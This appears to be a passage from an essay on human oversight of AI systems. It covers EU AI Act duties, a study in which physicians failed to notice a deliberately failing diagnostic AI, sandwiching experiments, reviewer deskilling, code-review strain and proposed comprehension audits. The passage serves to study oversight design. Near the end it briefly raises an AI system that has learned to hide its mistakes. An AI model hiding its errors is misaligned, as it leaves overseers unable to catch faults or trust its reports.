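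For the results that Lean has checked, nobody needs to read the proof or understand how the model found it. But someone still has to read the theorem because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the formal statement may not match the claim that people had in mind. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, which is true only because no such numbers exist. Two contradictory assumptions would make a longer theorem true for the same reason, and would be much harder to notice. Definitions can mislead as well. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a theorem that uses subtraction may mean something other than what a reader expects.

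Checking that a statement expresses the intended claim takes some of the competence needed to do the mathematics. So does judging whether the result matters, which a correct proof does not establish. A mathematician who needed one working day to judge each of the 722 manuscripts would spend nearly three years on them.

Outside mathematics, a proof can establish only what follows from its assumptions. Lean could verify the calculation that turns 200 clean patients into odds of 17 to 1 for the nurse's fold. But the calculation assumes that the cases are independent, and someone at the hospital would still have to check whether the disinfectant had changed in the same month.

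## Human reviewers in practice and what the findings imply for design

Organisations that use AI tend to have a member of staff check its output, and seldom use debates or formal proofs. According to BMJ (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. How much protection this gives depends on what the reviewer can notice.

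### What European law asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Under Article 14, developers must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answers. Under the European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and must support them.

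In July 2026 the European Union postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows no changes to Article 14. The amendments also leave Article 26's rule on competence unchanged, but they weaken a related duty in Article 4. Organisations must now support their staff in learning about AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies this change by citing the burden that a stricter duty would place on smaller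 firms.

The Act does not define the competence an overseer needs. Being able to do the task herself, which is one natural reading, is not enough if the system does it better. Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 per cent of the time, its reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 23 per cent of cases, and the AI will be right in 83 per cent of those. Accuracy falls to 80 per cent if she overrules it whenever they disagree, and stays at 95 per cent if she never does. She improves on the AI only by overruling it when her own judgement is more than 95 per cent likely to be right, so she has to know which cases those are.

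Some critics would therefore remove the reviewer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes their argument that a person who checks a system that is consistently better than they are only adds noise. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises the work of the law professor Nicholson Price, who wants regulators to test how medical AI performs with minimal supervision by clinicians. Experts would then check random samples of its work.

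Competence could also mean knowing how the system behaves. An overseer might know that it does badly on blurred scans, for example, even if she can't read a clear scan as well as it can. The Act's idea of a competent overseer can still hold in this weaker sense, but only if she notices when the system's behaviour changes. If she doesn't, the AI has real authority even though she has the formal authority to overrule it.

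### A failing system and 48 physicians

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether reviewers notice such a change. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Each sound came with a recommendation presented as an AI system's, which the researchers had edited so that nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, then five, then none. They told the physicians beforehand that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in tests. In the last ten trials, the picture of the sound on the screen came from a different recording, a further clue that something was wrong.

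The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block of ten to 58 per cent in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone would have. In the other three they did better than the AI, but worse than physicians did before they saw its recommendations. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians must have accepted 42 per cent of them. Afterwards only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 did.

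Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, a precaution known as cognitive forcing. This did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block these physicians got 52 per cent right, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite, so this difference needs confirming before anyone concludes that answering first lowers accuracy.

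The physicians who judged first also became less confident in their initial answers as the experiment went on, although those answers stayed just as accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96 per cent figure led physicians to question themselves rather than the AI. If they are right, the accuracy information that the AI Act obliges developers to give users could make a later malfunction harder to notice.

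Counting disagreements would have exposed the failure. Suppose a physician is right 80 per cent of the time on her own. If the AI were 96 per cent accurate, she would expect to disagree with it in about two cases out of ten. When it is always wrong, she disagrees with it in about eight. An AI with 96 per cent accuracy would produce that many disagreements in fewer than one in 5,000 blocks of ten cases. Few people keep such a count in their heads, but a hospital could do it automatically if it recorded both answers. Having physicians judge first may therefore help a hospital detect a malfunction even if it does not help the physician.

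In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) recommend dividing oversight in a similar way. One person corrects individual outputs, while others watch the system's behaviour over many cases and can have it retrained. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

The heart-sound experiment was artificial, because real systems seldom fail so fast and physicians normally have a patient in front of them. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, although more experienced physicians did no better. The mismatched pictures may also have confused people in the last block, so the AI's wrong answers may not account for the whole drop. But these reviewers had an easier job than the overseers of a very capable system, because they were better at the task than the failing AI. They still accepted errors they could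 have recognised by themselves, which suggests that reviewers are unlikely to catch errors beyond their own ability to recognise.

### Specialists who check afterwards

Researchers can measure how well reviewers do when a system knows more than they do only if someone knows the right answers. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed a test design called "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. Ordinary people use the model, without help from specialists, to reach answers they feel sure of. Specialists then check those answers.

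In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues used answer keys instead of specialists. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant to answer 100 exam questions, many on specialised subjects, or 100 questions on stories they did not have time to read. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. The results cover only eight people. The design requires reviewers who know less than the model, so the researchers had dropped one person from each group of five who did far better unaided than the others.

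Models have improved so much since 2022 that these scores are now mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because it measures how often reviewers confidently accept something wrong. A hospital could ask junior doctors to handle old cases with an AI system's help and have senior doctors mark the results. The experiments on debate with weak judges use much the same design. However, the design works only while some specialists are better than the model. Once none are, an organisation has to assume that reviewers who did well on easier tasks will also do well on harder ones.

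### Reviewers who lose their skill or run out of time

Specialists who rely on AI may become less skilled. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to oversee, because operators who seldom do a task by hand get worse at it but still have to take over when the machine fails.

A colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) suggests that this can happen quickly. They compared examinations that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients could explain part of the fall.

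People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those who had AI help understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster. This may become the larger problem, because most experienced reviewers today learned their work before AI could do it, and their successors may learn it with AI.

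Even skilled reviewers can read only a limited number of changes. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, models what happens when AI systems produce software changes faster than people can check them. Suppose each change relies on five pieces of background knowledge, such as an earlier design decision, and each piece has a 5 per cent chance of being out of date. About 23 per cent of changes then rely on something outdated, though not all of these are wrong. Suppose also that reviewers can read 100 changes a day and catch 80 per cent of the affected ones they read. If the AI makes 100 changes a day, about five affected changes get past them. If it makes 1,000, about 208 do. These figures come from assumptions rather than observation, and Gholinejad uses them to argue for his own tool, whose effect he has not measured.

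Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this strain in public software projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183 per cent. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per line fell to 46 per cent of their earlier rate for changes with no detectable AI use, and to 36 per cent for changes with detectable AI use.

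Someone who submits 2.83 times as much code and gets 46 per cent as many comments per line still gets about 30 per cent more comments in total. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures cover somewhat different sets of changes, but it fits reviewers spreading their attention over more code better than reviewers who have stopped caring. Bodkin and colleagues instead think the lower rate of comments per line suggests that reviewers are paying less attention.

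### Testing whether people understand the work

The strain may be greater inside AI companies, where a person can supervise and approve a model's work without understanding it. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result.

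In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed testing for such understanding with "comprehension audits". Independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and call in the people responsible at short notice. The meeting resembles a doctoral thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Staff have to explain how the work was designed, what it does and how it can fail. They may use software to find and display things, but not to produce answers. At least one of them must be able to answer each important question, and the auditors look for signs that the team already understood the work when approving it.

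If the team fails, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands that work. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its right to release anything. Individuals are not supposed to suffer for a failure, since fear of punishment would encourage them to hide what they do not know.

Auditors would need to examine only a sample. If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only one project in 20 would fail, auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance, so they would also have to look for warning signs such as missing documentation.

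Nobody has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that staff may cram for them, that companies may press auditors to be lenient, and that few independent auditors know enough about advanced AI. An engineer with good judgement might also fail because they can't put it into words, and a more fluent colleague might pass with a plausible but wrong explanation.

The audits do not require staff to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can. This makes the test feasible but limits what a pass can establish, because a team might know exactly how it trained a model and still have no idea what the model has learned.

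### Rules for designing oversight

A director who understands a claim but cannot tell whether to believe it should test the source on cases with known answers before relying on it elsewhere. He should also test the reviewers by planting known errors in the work they review and measuring how many they catch, as Neely (2026) recommends in *A human in the loop is not a control*. The test has to be fairly large, because a reviewer who catches 12 errors out of 20 might have a true rate anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent. Testing for rare faults takes even more cases, since a system that makes a serious error once in 100 cases has about a 5 per cent chance of making none in 300. Even a large test cannot cover questions that nobody has answered or errors that nobody knew how to plant.

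People and AI systems that cannot put their knowledge into words need a way to raise an alarm without fully justifying it, as Toyota's workers do by pulling a cord. The organisation should also count each one's false alarms to build a track record. Suppose one case in 500 has a serious fault, and a nurse or an AI system raises an alarm in 80 per cent of faulty cases and 2 per cent of sound ones. In 10,000 cases, that produces 16 real alarms and about 200 false ones. If each check costs 1 unit and each missed fault costs 50, checking every alarm costs about 216 units and saves 800, even though more than nine in ten alarms are false.

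The count can mislead, because an inspector who finds nothing may have missed the fault. If managers use the count to punish people, staff will stop raising alarms. An AI system that has learned to hide its mistakes may not raise any. Alarms are also better for reporting dangers than for suggesting improvements. The nurse has no emergency to report about her fold, so she would need a right to ask for a trial of it.

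Reviewers should keep practising the task, or they will lose the related knowledge that lets them see why something matters. Working without AI on some cases would give them practice, but patients might get worse care if the AI is more accurate. If reviewers instead judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, they get practice with much less of this risk, and the hospital gets the record of disagreements it needs to spot a malfunction. This takes extra time, and the heart-sound study gives no reason to expect it to improve decisions straight away. Practice can help reviewers take over if the system fails, even though it cannot make them better than a system that has overtaken the best of them.

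Reports should include some of the evidence behind their conclusions, to limit uncertainty absorption. "The new fold may reduce infections" would be much more useful if followed by "no infections in 200 patients, in the same months as a change of disinfectant". The AI Act requires logs of what a system did, which help investigators later, but the logs don't have to include the system's reasons.

Written records also go out of date. Gholinejad examined 452 popular software projects and found that about half contained a file of instructions for AI programming tools. In a typical file that named locations within the project, between 9.5 and 22 per cent of those locations could not be found. If an organisation rewards documentation for its own sake, staff will spend their time on whatever is easiest to document, as Stein predicted of loan officers.

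Evaluators who cannot judge a decision beforehand should delegate it only if they can later see and undo mistakes. The director could let another ward use the nurse's fold for its next 200 patients. He would expect nine or ten infections if the fold made no difference and none if it prevented them, and he could go back to the old procedure at any time. Going back would not undo infections that patients already had, so the trial should also stop early if infections rise. By contrast, Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in AI research may end up in a trained model, where it is expensive to correct and perhaps impossible to detect.

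This rule is hard to apply when the evaluator does not know what a mistake would look like. It can also be too cautious, because declining to delegate a decision can do harm too. Price argues that medical AI could help people who have little access to doctors, and for them the alternative to an unsupervised system may be no diagnosis. Delegation can also become harder to reverse over time. If a hospital hands a task to an AI system and stops training people to do it, after ten years it may still be able to switch the system off but have nobody on staff who can do the work.
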